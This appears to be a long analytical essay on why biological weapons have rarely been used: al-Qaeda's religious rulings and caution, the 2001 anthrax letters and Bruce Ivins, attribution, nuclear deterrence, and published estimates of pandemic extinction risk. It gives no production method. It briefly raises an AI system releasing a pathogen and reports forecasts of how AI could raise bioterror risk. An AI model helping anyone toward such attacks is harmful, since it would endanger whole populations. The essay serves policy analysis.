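The most cited text is a fatwa, or religious ruling, that the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd issued in May 2003. Anne Stenersen, who studies al-Qaeda's thinking on these weapons, notes that writers often use it as proof of the group's intentions. Al-Fahd argued that Muslims could retaliate against an aggressor with equal force, and he cited a count of nearly 10 million Muslims killed directly or indirectly by American weapons. He allowed the use of weapons of mass destruction even if they wiped out the enemy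 and their descendants.

That permission has no upper limit on enemy deaths, but it does not extend easily to a pandemic. There are about 2 billion Muslims, roughly a quarter of humanity. A disease that killed one person in 200 everywhere would kill

2,000,000,000 × 0.005 = 10 million

of them, as many as al-Fahd blamed on the United States. The real number would probably be higher, because many Muslims live in countries with weak health services. A leader who accepted al-Fahd's reasoning in full would still have had to explain why avenging those deaths required as many again.

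To justify attacks that kill other Muslims, jihadist writers cite *tatarrus*, a doctrine from the classical Islamic law of war. It permits a commander, in special circumstances, to attack an enemy even though the attack may also kill non-combatants, including Muslims. By 2010 bin Laden thought his allies were abusing it. *Letters from Abbottabad* (Lahoud, Caudill and colleagues, 2012) examines 17 documents that American forces captured in the house where he died. In public he denounced the West and its allies, but in private he was preoccupied with the Muslims whom other jihadists were killing. He complained that these jihadists had turned a rare exception into a normal practice and lost the sympathy of ordinary Muslims, and he planned to announce a "new phase" in which they would correct their mistakes.

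He was writing about ordinary attacks, which had killed thousands of Muslims. Someone troubled by that toll, perhaps only because of its effect on public opinion, would probably not have welcomed a pandemic. The letters are the best evidence that at least one such leader thought the way the self-defeat objection describes. But they are a small selection, chosen for release by the American government from thousands of captured items.

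The letters also show that bin Laden had little control over the regional groups that used al-Qaeda's name. He wanted their leaders to sign a memorandum promising to consult his circle before acting, and Lahoud and colleagues conclude that he was struggling to exercise even minimal influence. If a branch had acquired a contagious weapon, his caution might have made no difference.

A cautious leader might also misjudge the disease. Harmouch quotes the al-Qaeda strategist Abu Musab al-Suri proposing to infect enemy soldiers with "temporary viral illnesses". He apparently expected the virus to stay among the soldiers and then go away. COVID-19 may have made this mistake less likely. Al-Qaeda commented with some satisfaction on the ruined economies of major nations, but in March 2020 the Islamic State's newsletter told its followers to wash their hands and stay away from infected countries.

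Other al-Qaeda texts present the weapons mainly as a deterrent. Bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist in November 2001 that he had chemical and nuclear weapons for this purpose, though American experts found no credible sign that he had nuclear material. Mowatt-Larssen thinks bin Laden wanted the weapons for an attack. But in a 2023 book Saif al-Adel, now the group's de facto leader, wrote that only weapons of mass destruction could deter America, Europe and Russia, and that their use would depend on what the enemy did. If al-Qaeda now wants a deterrent, a contagious disease would serve it as badly as it would serve a government.

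### Attacks that need an audience

Terrorists with political aims also need people to notice their attacks, because attention advances their cause. Participants at the Livermore workshop that Buchanan and colleagues summarise thought that some large, well-funded groups could probably develop biological weapons, now or eventually, if they wanted to. Almost none want to, and such groups overwhelmingly prefer dramatic attacks that the public can see at once and trace to them. An outbreak would look at first like any other illness, and the group behind it might get no credit even if the suffering was severe.

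Officials took a year to recognise the Oregon poisoning as deliberate. That delay suited the Rajneeshees but would have been useless to al-Qaeda. A group could claim responsibility for an outbreak afterwards, but it would have to prove the claim. If it announced the attack beforehand, doctors and police would have time to respond. And if the public believed the claim, the group's own supporters would know to blame it for the deaths among them.

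Groups do not always want immediate credit. Bin Laden denied involvement in the September 11 attacks within days and did not plainly accept responsibility in public until 2004. Being seen to attack therefore seems to matter more than claiming the attack promptly, and a disease outbreak is not visibly an attack. The need for an audience also eases the usual problem with deterrence by punishment, which is identifying the attacker. A government that released a disease would try to hide its part, but a group seeking publicity would eventually have to identify itself, making the investigators' work much easier. Even then, punishment might not deter people who expect to die fighting.

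Apocalyptic groups such as Aum may not need an audience, but the workshop's participants noted that they are few and usually small. Most of the groups that might want to start a pandemic therefore lack the ability, and the more capable groups do not want to. This reasoning explains much of the record, but it fits al-Qaeda before 2001 poorly, because al-Qaeda was a capable political group whose leaders wanted a biological weapon, though not a contagious one.

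### The puzzle of non-use

The workshop's participants were not satisfied with their own answer, and concluded that non-use by terrorists, as well as by armies, has "no good explanation". According to the workshop's summary, nobody knows whether the adversaries' intentions are secrets or mysteries. In intelligence work, a secret is a fact that someone is hiding and a spy might discover, while a mystery has no answer yet, perhaps because the people concerned have not made up their minds.

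The choice of other weapons is less puzzling if biological weapons are hard to make. The summary says in its main conclusions that technical barriers "seem low", but participants in the session on terrorism thought that a usable weapon would remain too hard for individuals and small apocalyptic groups. Al-Qaeda's experience suggests that the barriers were high in 2001, since two years of organised work left it with little ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the Islamic State, which does not seem to have tried very hard, though its leaders may have held back because they expected to fail.

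Groups passed over biological weapons because they had better alternatives in more of the ordinary cases. In 2016, one man with guns and no training from any group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States since 2001. Writing in CTC Sentinel, Bergen uses the attack to show why terrorists stick to methods they know will work. Suppose that a shooting has a 90% chance of killing 20 people, and a biological plot has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 100,000. On average the shooting would kill 18 people and the plot 100, but the plot would fail 999 times in 1,000. Most groups would choose the shooting because their recruits and donors expect results.

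Al-Qaeda's leaders did not always choose the easiest weapon. Zawahiri called off a fairly simple chemical attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better". Mowatt-Larssen infers that the leaders chose weapons for their effect on a target rather than their convenience, and that after the September 11 attacks they may have been unwilling to settle for an attack smaller than those. If so, the ease of shooting people would not have been a reason for them to give up on using disease as a weapon.

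Fear of blowback only partly explains terrorists' choice of weapons, as it does for states. Al-Qaeda's choice of anthrax is consistent with its leaders wanting a weapon that would not spread beyond its target. Mowatt-Larssen suggests they had learned that pathogens are hard to control. But no published document shows that this was why they chose anthrax, and they may simply have thought it the most practical option.

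A moral taboo probably has some effect, since a group whose members had no qualms about weapons of mass destruction would not need a fatwa permitting them. *Al Qaeda's Religious Justification of Nuclear Terrorism* (Mowatt-Larssen, 2010) examines the debate among Muslims over whether such weapons can ever be lawful. But the taboo did little to restrain the Islamic State, which paid its fighters to use poison gas. It may matter more among the scientists such groups need to recruit, most of whom would not want to help cause a plague.

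Harmouch rejects nearly all of these explanations. In her view, al-Qaeda had both the intent and the technical capability, and held back only because the United States and its allies destroyed its laboratories, arrested or killed its specialists and kept up the pressure for years. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who gives the intelligence agencies most of the credit. Morell is not a neutral judge of their work, but the invasion did end the Afghan programme. The Islamic State is a useful test of her argument, because for about three years it had the territory, money and recruits that al-Qaeda had lost, and it put its effort into chemical weapons. The test is imperfect because coalition aircraft were bombing the group throughout that period.

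Some attempts may also have gone unnoticed. The agencies would have missed much of al-Qaeda's work if soldiers had not found the papers, and a failed release might have caused a few illnesses that doctors took for natural ones. Unnoticed attempts could explain why so few are on record, but not why there has been no catastrophe, because people would notice a pandemic even if they never learned that someone had started it.

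Several modest reasons may be enough together. Imagine 200 groups willing to kill on a large scale. If 5% of them wanted to use disease, a tenth of those had the means, and a tenth of those escaped the police and succeeded, the expected number of successful attacks would be

200 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1

so the most likely record would be no attacks at all. The same result follows if half the groups wanted to use disease but only one in 100 of those had the means. The two cases look identical today, but they would diverge if the means became available to everyone. The expected number would rise to one in the first case and to ten in the second.

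Experts disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Bergen thinks high barriers stopped terrorists, and he expects AI and synthetic biology to lower those barriers. Participants at Livermore were cautiously optimistic that the threat would stay fairly low, because even groups that acquired the means would probably still prefer other weapons.

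## The 2001 anthrax letters: finding the attacker and threatening punishment

The technical barriers that may have stopped terrorist groups are much lower for people who work with dangerous pathogens for a living. In the weeks after the September 11 attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax to two American senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After seven years the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who had spent his career working on an anthrax vaccine.

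### Seven years of investigation

The letters looked like the work of jihadists because the sender dated them 11 September 2001 and ended each with "Allah is great". The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) counts at least five envelopes, posted in two batches about three weeks apart. Although anthrax is not contagious, it reached people the sender had not addressed. The dead included two postal workers, a New York hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, as well as a photo editor at a Florida publisher. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one mail centre in Washington stayed closed for more than two years.

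At first the investigators did not know whether the attacker was a foreign state, a terrorist organisation or a lone American. They conducted more than 10,000 interviews on six continents and considered over 1,000 possible suspects. In August 2002 the public learned that one of them was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He had once had access to the strain of anthrax used in the letters and had been taking an antibiotic that doctors use against it, though an infection explained the prescriptions. The investigators eventually ruled him out because he had never had access to the batch they were looking for. In 2008 the government settled with him for $5.8 million.

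In 2007, the investigators traced the anthrax in the letters to that batch, which Ivins kept at the same institute. They ruled out the other people with access and prepared to charge him. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment, so no jury heard the evidence.

Ivins's lawyer, Paul Kemp, said there was "absolutely no evidence he did anything", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. Rush Holt, a congressman from the part of New Jersey where the sender had posted the letters, doubted that the case would stand up in court. A scientific committee then reviewed the FBI's laboratory work and found that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish the anthrax's origin, the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports. The finding did not clear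 Ivins, as the committee called the science "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", the Associated Press (2011) reported.

The committee's doubt matters because the rest of the case was circumstantial, and circumstantial evidence is much stronger when there are few possible suspects. Suppose that 100 people are equally likely to be guilty, that the guilty one is sure to behave suspiciously, and that one innocent person in 50 would behave the same way by chance. The probability that a given person who behaves suspiciously is guilty is then

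1 / (1 + 99 × 0.02) ≈ 34%

If laboratory work narrows the list to ten people, someone who shows the same behaviour has about an 85% probability of being the attacker. Investigators who look at a thousand people should expect to find coincidences like Hatfill's prescriptions.

### What the sender may have wanted

According to the Department of Justice, Ivins's career was in trouble by the summer of 2001. The vaccine he had worked on for more than 20 years was failing its potency tests, and critics blamed it for the illnesses of Gulf War veterans. His managers were thinking of moving him to work on another disease. Within a few months of the attacks, regulators had approved the vaccine and his programme had recovered. He had also written to colleagues about paranoid and delusional thoughts that frightened him.

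Officials suggested that Ivins might have wanted to show how important his vaccine was, but The Washington Times (2008) noted that nobody would ever know his motive for sure. He never confessed, and the theory rests largely on his e-mails and how well the timing fits.

If the theory is right, the sender was a scientist who wanted people to value his research. A pandemic would have defeated that aim, because he needed a working government to pay for the research. The notes to the news organisations included advice to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender wanted to frighten people more than to kill them. The later notes to the senators did not include this advice.

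### Skilled people with ordinary motives

On the official account, one man acting alone killed five people with a biological weapon, which Aum failed to do despite its fortune and staff of scientists. He already had the practical skill that Ouagrham-Gormley thinks secret groups struggle to acquire, and his employer provided the laboratory. He also had no recruits who might go to the police, as R.I.S.E.'s recruits did. A woman who had known him at university told investigators in early 2002 that she suspected him, but they took years to focus on him.

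Insiders are much more likely to want a limited attack than the end of humanity. Suppose that 20,000 people have the necessary skills. If one person in a million has omnicidal intent, and skilled people are no different from anyone else, the expected number of would-be exterminators among them is

20,000 × 0.000001 = 0.02

If one in 10,000 would use disease because of a grievance, a failing career or a delusion, the expected number is two. (All these figures are invented.)

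As a researcher, Ivins had access to anthrax, which does not spread between people. Someone with a similar motive who studied a contagious pathogen might use it instead, and might wrongly trust their own expertise to keep the outbreak small.

Laboratories can vet their staff and limit who works alone, but warning signs are hard to interpret. Ivins was receiving treatment for his mental health before the attacks, but most people with depression or paranoia never hurt anyone, and dismissing employees who ask for help would discourage others from asking. The United States responded to the letters by greatly expanding its research on biological defence, which meant training more people to handle dangerous pathogens, though some of them may develop vaccines that would limit an outbreak.

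### When punishment deters

Punishment deters only someone who expects to be identified, expects to live long enough to suffer the penalty, and cares about it. If i is the attacker's estimate of the chance of being identified, s the chance of then being alive and within reach, and L the loss that the punishment would bring, then

expected punishment = i × s × L

The sender of the letters evidently hoped to keep i low, since the notes pointed to somebody else. L could hardly have been higher, because prosecutors were preparing to charge Ivins with using a weapon of mass destruction, which can carry the death penalty when someone has died. Suppose that L is 1,000, s is 90% and i is only 1%. The expected punishment is then 9 units. Doubling L would raise it only to 18, while increasing i, the chance of identification, to 20% would raise it to 180. Governments that already threaten death or life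 imprisonment would therefore gain much more from better investigation than from harsher sentences.

Better investigation would not deter someone like Bartkus, who died in the Palm Springs bombing, because s is zero for an attacker who plans to die. Ivins's case is less clear. He lived for nearly seven years after the attacks and killed himself only when he knew that prosecutors were closing in, so he may have feared punishment a great deal but thought he would escape it.

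### Three questions about an outbreak

To attribute an outbreak, investigators have to establish whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate, which laboratory or other source the pathogen came from, and who ordered its release. In 2001 they knew within days that the outbreak was deliberate. When doctors diagnosed the first victim, the health secretary mentioned that the man had recently drunk from a stream, but eight days later the FBI recovered one of the anthrax letters.

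Investigators did not trace the source until 2007, and people can blame the wrong culprit even when they have identified the source correctly. The anthrax came from an American military laboratory, but the American government had not ordered the attack. If the anthrax had been traced to a foreign army's laboratory in autumn 2001, few people in Washington would have believed that one of its employees had acted alone.

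A contagious disease makes all of this harder. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that investigators need early samples, reference material to compare them with, and a clear picture of how the disease emerged and spread. In 2001 the infected people had probably all been near contaminated mail, so investigators could trace the infections back to the letters through their workplaces. If new cases of a contagious disease doubled every week from a single case, and doctors noticed it only once there were 1,000 new cases a week, the release would have happened ten weeks earlier. By then, the first patients might have recovered or died without anyone testing them.

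Worldwide spread also removes a clue about who was responsible. When an attack harms one country, suspicion falls on its enemies. A pandemic would harm every country, including the one whose government started it. A government willing to accept deaths among its own people could cite them as evidence of its innocence and blame nature or an accident.

COVID-19 shows how hard even the first question can be. The World Health Organization tried to get early data and samples from China and largely failed. More than six years later, the dispute over the virus's origin is unresolved. But American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that nobody had developed it as a weapon. Investigators can therefore sometimes rule out the most alarming explanation without identifying the right one, which would matter a great deal to a government considering retaliation.

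### What American investigators can do now

In the fifth chapter of the Belfer Center's August 2026 report, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list the abilities that reliable attribution would require and judge how far the United States has them.

| Ability | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detect known diseases in people, animals, plants and the environment | Exists in fragments, without enough money or coordination |
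| Recognise that someone engineered a pathogen | In early research |
| Spot signs of a pathogen unlike any known one | Does not exist as a national capability |
| Combine health, police and intelligence data quickly | Does not exist |
| Obtain samples and data from other countries | Deteriorating rapidly |

Engineered pathogens may be traceable to the laboratory that designed them, because laboratories have habits in how they design DNA. In a 2020 competition, a computer program used these habits to name the correct laboratory in about 82% of cases. The program can recognise only laboratories whose work is in its reference data, and most of those that handle the most dangerous pathogens are missing. The Belfer paper recommends that Congress fund a national reference library that would include them. An 82% success rate would be very useful to investigators who could follow up each lead, but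 it is too low to justify starting a war. Even a perfect match would identify only the pathogen's designer, who might not be the person who released it.

Much of the difficulty in tracing an attack is institutional. Police want to preserve samples as evidence, while doctors want to share them so that others can work on treatments, and no single federal authority oversees the procedures for settling such conflicts. In 2025 the health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, though a court has blocked some of the cuts. The United States has also left the World Health Organization and withdrawn health staff from other countries. The UN has had a mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks since 1987, but nobody has invoked it for a biological one. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that showing an ability to trace attacks matters as much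 as having it. By the same reasoning, well-publicised cuts could weaken deterrence even before they hamper an investigation.

Better attribution would have a limited effect even if all this were fixed, because it threatens only attackers who want to stay hidden. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher writing in the NTI collection, guesses that about half of the reason states pursue biological weapons is the prospect of a covert attack, and that effective attribution could remove at most half of that incentive. That gives an upper limit of

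0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

on the reduction in biological weapons activity, and his full range is 10% to 25%. These are guesses, as he acknowledges, but they show why attribution cannot carry most of the weight. He expects that intelligence work to expose secret programmes would achieve more, since it could also discourage states that want to build a weapon secretly and announce it later.

### Answering disease with nuclear weapons

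Lewis also points out that identifying an attacker deters nobody unless punishment is likely to follow. A weak country would have to persuade allies or the UN to punish the attacker, while the United States could act on its own judgment. The most severe punishment the United States could threaten is a nuclear strike.

The United States has hinted at nuclear retaliation before. In January 1991, shortly before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq had both kinds of weapon and used neither, but it did set fire to the oil fields. James Baker, then secretary of state, later wrote that Bush had already decided against nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack. The bluff may have deterred Saddam from using these weapons, or he may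 have been more afraid that the Americans would march on Baghdad and remove him.

The United States last formally stated its policy in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none and comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For other countries, it left open a nuclear response to a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. A biological attack by Russia, China or North Korea might qualify, but the government deliberately left the line unclear. In *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, Tune (2026) reports a similarly broad warning from Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for both nuclear deterrence and biological defence. Kadlec spoke of a wide range of possible responses and said that anyone who used biological weapons would regret it.

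Whether an enemy would believe the nuclear threat is disputed. Defense News' *The US must separate nuclear deterrence from biological weapons* (2021) argues that an enemy probably would not, because several chemical attacks happened while the policy was in force, and American officials believed that Russia and North Korea had biological programmes anyway. This evidence is fairly weak, because the chemical attacks were so small and targeted that nobody would have expected a nuclear reply, and a threat can deter a state from using a weapon even if it does not stop the state from building one.

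A better reason for doubt is that attribution takes time. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) note in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* that a biological weapon's effects may be delayed or ambiguous and its source hard to identify. A year after the first deaths, a president might have to decide whether to order a nuclear strike when the evidence still left a one-in-five chance of killing people in the wrong country. If the accused country also had nuclear weapons, it could strike back.

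The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the threat is believable and that this is what makes it dangerous. Sagan (2000) calls the problem a "commitment trap": a president who had made the threat and suffered an attack anyway would feel compelled to carry it out, to protect a reputation for keeping commitments. Suppose that the threat cuts the chance of a biological attack from 10% to 4%, but raises the chance of a nuclear response to such an attack from 5% to 50%. The overall chance of nuclear use is

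without the threat: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

with the threat: 0.04 × 0.50 = 2%

The threat would prevent more than half of the biological attacks but make a nuclear strike four times as likely. With these figures, the threat would have to cut the chance of a biological attack below 1% to avoid making a nuclear strike more likely.

The Pentagon is now reviewing its nuclear strategy. Under Secretary Elbridge Colby wants "credible, rational nuclear options" for limited regional wars, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). The association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that adding such options would increase the risk of nuclear war. An enemy might find the threat of a limited nuclear strike in response to a biological attack more believable than the threat of a large one, but a president might also be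 more willing to order a limited strike on doubtful evidence.

A nuclear threat also requires a country to target, so it is useless against a small group with no territory or an insider in the defender's own laboratories. The FBI blamed the 2001 letters on such an insider, who lived in Frederick, Maryland.

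## The published estimates of the probability

The more likely a biological attack is, the more risk it is worth taking to deter it. A nuclear threat that makes nuclear war more likely would be much harder to justify if the chance of an attack were one in a million a year than if it were one in a thousand. Published estimates vary even more widely than that. For an existential catastrophe from a human-made pandemic, the best-known high estimate works out at about one in 3,000 a year, and the lowest of the main estimates is about one in 60 million.

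Forecasters disagree partly because they are answering different questions. One may estimate the chance of extinction and another the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and many count accidents together with attacks. But their estimates differ widely even when the question is the same, because nobody has data on how often a terrible pandemic would lead to human extinction.

### Rebuilding one estimate

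Millett and Snyder-Beattie published three models in 2017 and warned that all three were rough guesses. The easiest to check starts with laboratory research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a report for the American government, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident during such research in the United States would start a global pandemic.

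Gryphon thought deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure. They then multiplied it by four, on the assumption that a quarter of the world's relevant research takes place in the United States:

chance of a pandemic = (0.002% to 0.1%) × 2 × 4 = 0.016% to 0.8% a year

Finally, they assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe:

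chance of an existential catastrophe = (0.016% to 0.8%) × 1/10,000 = 0.0000016% to 0.00008% a year

That is between one in 62.5 million and one in 1.25 million. They call the figure of one in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", and changing it to one in 100 would multiply the result by 100, to between 0.00016% and 0.008% a year, or as much as one in 12,500. Gryphon's work on accidents does not help to choose between the two figures. RAND's finding that isolated communities would be hard to reach is a reason to choose a low figure, but it does not show whether that figure should be one in 100 or one in a million.

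Only half of the total comes from deliberate misuse. The model also applies the same one-in-10,000 probability to accidents and attacks, although someone trying to cause the worst possible outcome would presumably be more likely to cause it than someone who made a mistake.

### Asking people for a number

Another of the three models relies on an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably think catastrophes are more likely than most of their colleagues do, and the survey did not correct for this.

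The best-known estimate is from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at one in 30 over the next hundred years. Ord, a philosopher, based the figure on his overall judgement rather than a model, and it covers a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic attempt with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts, 14 of them on biological risk, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions. Williams, who reported the biological results with the institute, gives the median estimates for extinction from any pathogen by 2100 as 1.01% among the biological experts and 0.012% among the superforecasters. The organisers defined extinction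 as a population below 5,000. Engineered pathogens made up nearly all of the risk, at about 1% and 0.01%, according to figures in Grilo (2024), *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*

Participants in the tournament did not debate these estimates, because the organisers worried that discussing extinction by disease might produce dangerous information. The organisers asked about it only in surveys before and after the tournament, and did not ask for reasons. Only seven biological experts completed the second survey, so their median is one person's answer. The organisers recruited experts through university departments and laboratories, but also through organisations that work on existential risk and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people worry about such risks. The organisers believe their biological experts were more concerned about extinction than typical specialists.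 The superforecasters had a better record of accuracy, but mostly on short-term questions.

The hundredfold gap between the groups is puzzling because their estimates were fairly similar for particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological attacks. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for those routes. The experts may also have been considering a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

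Participants debated smaller biological attacks, and many raised a version of the self-defeat objection, arguing that such weapons were hard to aim and that attackers had better alternatives. One was "struggling to see the incentive" for a state to use disease on a mass scale. Others replied that a country without nuclear weapons might want a disease as a deterrent, and that a group that wanted to kill everyone would not care who caught it.

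### Extrapolating from past death tolls

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's remaining model uses the death tolls of past attacks and wars. Small attacks are much more common than large ones, and the frequency seems to fall in a regular pattern called a power law. If X is the number of people an attack kills, the chance that it kills at least x people is roughly

P(X ≥ x) = x^(−α)

where a larger α means that very deadly attacks are rarer. For chemical and biological terrorism, Millett and Snyder-Beattie set α at 0.5, so an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times less likely. Extending the pattern to 5 billion deaths gives a probability of 0.000014 per attack. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on this scale would lead to extinction, so the annual risk is about 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

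One attack a year seems too high. The formula describes attacks that kill at least one person, but only the 2001 anthrax letters did so in the four decades of bioterrorism incidents they cite. Counting only fatal attacks would reduce the terrorism estimate about fortyfold.

The choice of α makes an even larger difference. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 would reduce the chance that an attack kills 5 billion people from one in 71,000 to one in 5 billion.

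Extrapolation is uncertain even for attacks that have happened. The September 11 attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest terrorist attack. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack that large since 1968. An attack of that size was therefore not extremely unlikely, but the highest estimate of its probability was about three times the lowest.

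The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extended the trend in death tolls from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to the whole human population and got a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction over 50 years. Titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The trend holds over a roughly thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation extends it by another factor of ten million. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism model also extends a power law from past attacks, but it gives a chance of about 70 in a million over 50 years, more than 20,000 times as high.

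Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the risk is far lower than a simple power law suggests. In 2023 he fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to terrorist deaths as a share of the world's population, and he describes the resulting chance that an attack would cause extinction as "astronomically low". He means this as a prior, a starting estimate that people should revise if they have other evidence, but he thinks it would take extraordinary evidence to make extinction reasonably likely.

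Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024) makes a similar argument about armed conflict, using data from 1400 to 2000. The frequency of deadlier years drops much faster once annual deaths exceed about 0.1% of humanity. Fitting a power law to the 32 worst years gives an annual extinction risk of about 9 in a trillion. Fitting it to nearly half of the years gives about 0.012%, which is more than ten million times higher. Grilo puts more weight on the worst years because they are closest to extinction. That is reasonable, but conflict killed only about 1% of humanity even in the worst year, so the estimate still requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

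When Grilo applied the method to epidemics between 1500 and 2023, the risk was no longer astronomically low. Most of his reported results were between one in a million and one in 1,200 a year, depending on how many of the worst years he included. The worst years were mainly in the sixteenth century, when European diseases devastated the Americas. No population that large is isolated from the rest of the world's diseases today, and Grilo personally guesses that natural pandemics have less than a one-in-10-billion chance of causing extinction each year. A deliberate pandemic is both an attack and an epidemic, so it is unclear whether an estimate should start from the history of attacks or the very different history of epidemics.

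Past attacks also may not predict what people could do with new technology. In 1944, nobody could have predicted from the record of deaths from individual bombs that a single bomb would kill tens of thousands of people the next year. Grilo replies that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, and that the data still suggest a tiny extinction risk. His reply answers the objection that technology in general is advancing, but it works less well if a new technology lets a few people do what once took an army.

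It is also hard to be confident enough in any model to accept an estimate of 9 in a trillion. Suppose we were 99.99% sure that Grilo's model was right, and gave the remaining 0.01% to a model with a risk of one in a million. The second model would add 100 in a trillion, more than ten times Grilo's estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make the same general point, that when an estimate is extremely low, uncertainty usually makes the risk higher.

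The table below converts the main estimates for pandemics and biological weapons into annual risks, assuming that the risk is the same every year.

| Estimate | Event | Published figure | Approximate annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 over 100 years | 1 in 3,000 |
| Oxford conference survey, 2008 | Extinction from an engineered pandemic | 2% by 2100 | 1 in 4,600 |
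| Tournament's biological experts, 2022 | Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% by 2100 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism | Extinction from biological terrorism | 1.4 in a million a year | 1 in 700,000 |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% by 2100 | 1 in 780,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, war | Extinction from biological warfare | 0.5 in a million a year | 1 in 2 million |
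| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research | Existential catastrophe from a research accident or misuse | 0.0000016% to 0.00008% a year | 1 in 62.5 million to 1 in 1.25 million |

The three highest estimates are all personal judgements, mostly from people with a particular interest in catastrophic risks. Such judgements can depend heavily on how the question is asked. titotal describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

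### Estimates for smaller disasters

Estimates for epidemics that most people would survive require less extrapolation from past experience, but they can still depend on a large assumption. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, estimates the annual chance of a deliberate pandemic that could bring down civilisation, but the estimate applies only if an agent capable of causing one is already publicly known.

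They began by counting people who had attempted mass murder and had, or could easily have gained, the relevant scientific skills. They found between one and four over about 50 years. The clearest case was Endo Seiichi, a virologist in Aum. The others were two members of al-Qaeda and a neuroscience student who opened fire in a Colorado cinema in 2012. They left out Bruce Ivins because they saw no evidence that he was willing to kill indiscriminately.

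They multiplied the count by two to four to include people who might train for such an attack if they thought it would work. This gave 2 to 16 people over 50 years, or 0.04 to 0.32 attempts a year. They assumed a 70% chance that an attempt would infect someone and a 50% to 99% chance that the infection would then cause an outbreak:

(0.04 to 0.32) × 0.7 × (0.50 to 0.99) = 1.4% to 22.2% a year

If the risk stayed at that level for ten years, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be between 13% and 92%. But Gopal and colleagues do not estimate how likely such an agent is to become known. If there were a 1% chance that one was known in a given year, the overall risk for that year would be 0.014% to 0.22%.

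Their count also assumes that people who commit mass murder would be willing to start a pandemic. Someone who shoots strangers in a cinema might not want to kill his own family, and al-Qaeda's leaders pursued a weapon that was not contagious. The self-defeat objection is a reason to think the count is too high. But Gopal and colleagues point out that the count misses would-be attackers whom the police stopped quietly and does not allow for the growing number of people with scientific training.

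Other researchers have asked forecasters about human-caused epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths, a threshold far below COVID-19's death toll. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports estimates of the risk for 2028 from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included staff of leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank researchers. Over three quarters had doctorates.

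The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. In one scenario where AI greatly increased what non-experts could do, the experts put the risk at 1.25%, but estimated that protections on AI models and checks on orders for genetic material would lower it to 0.4%.

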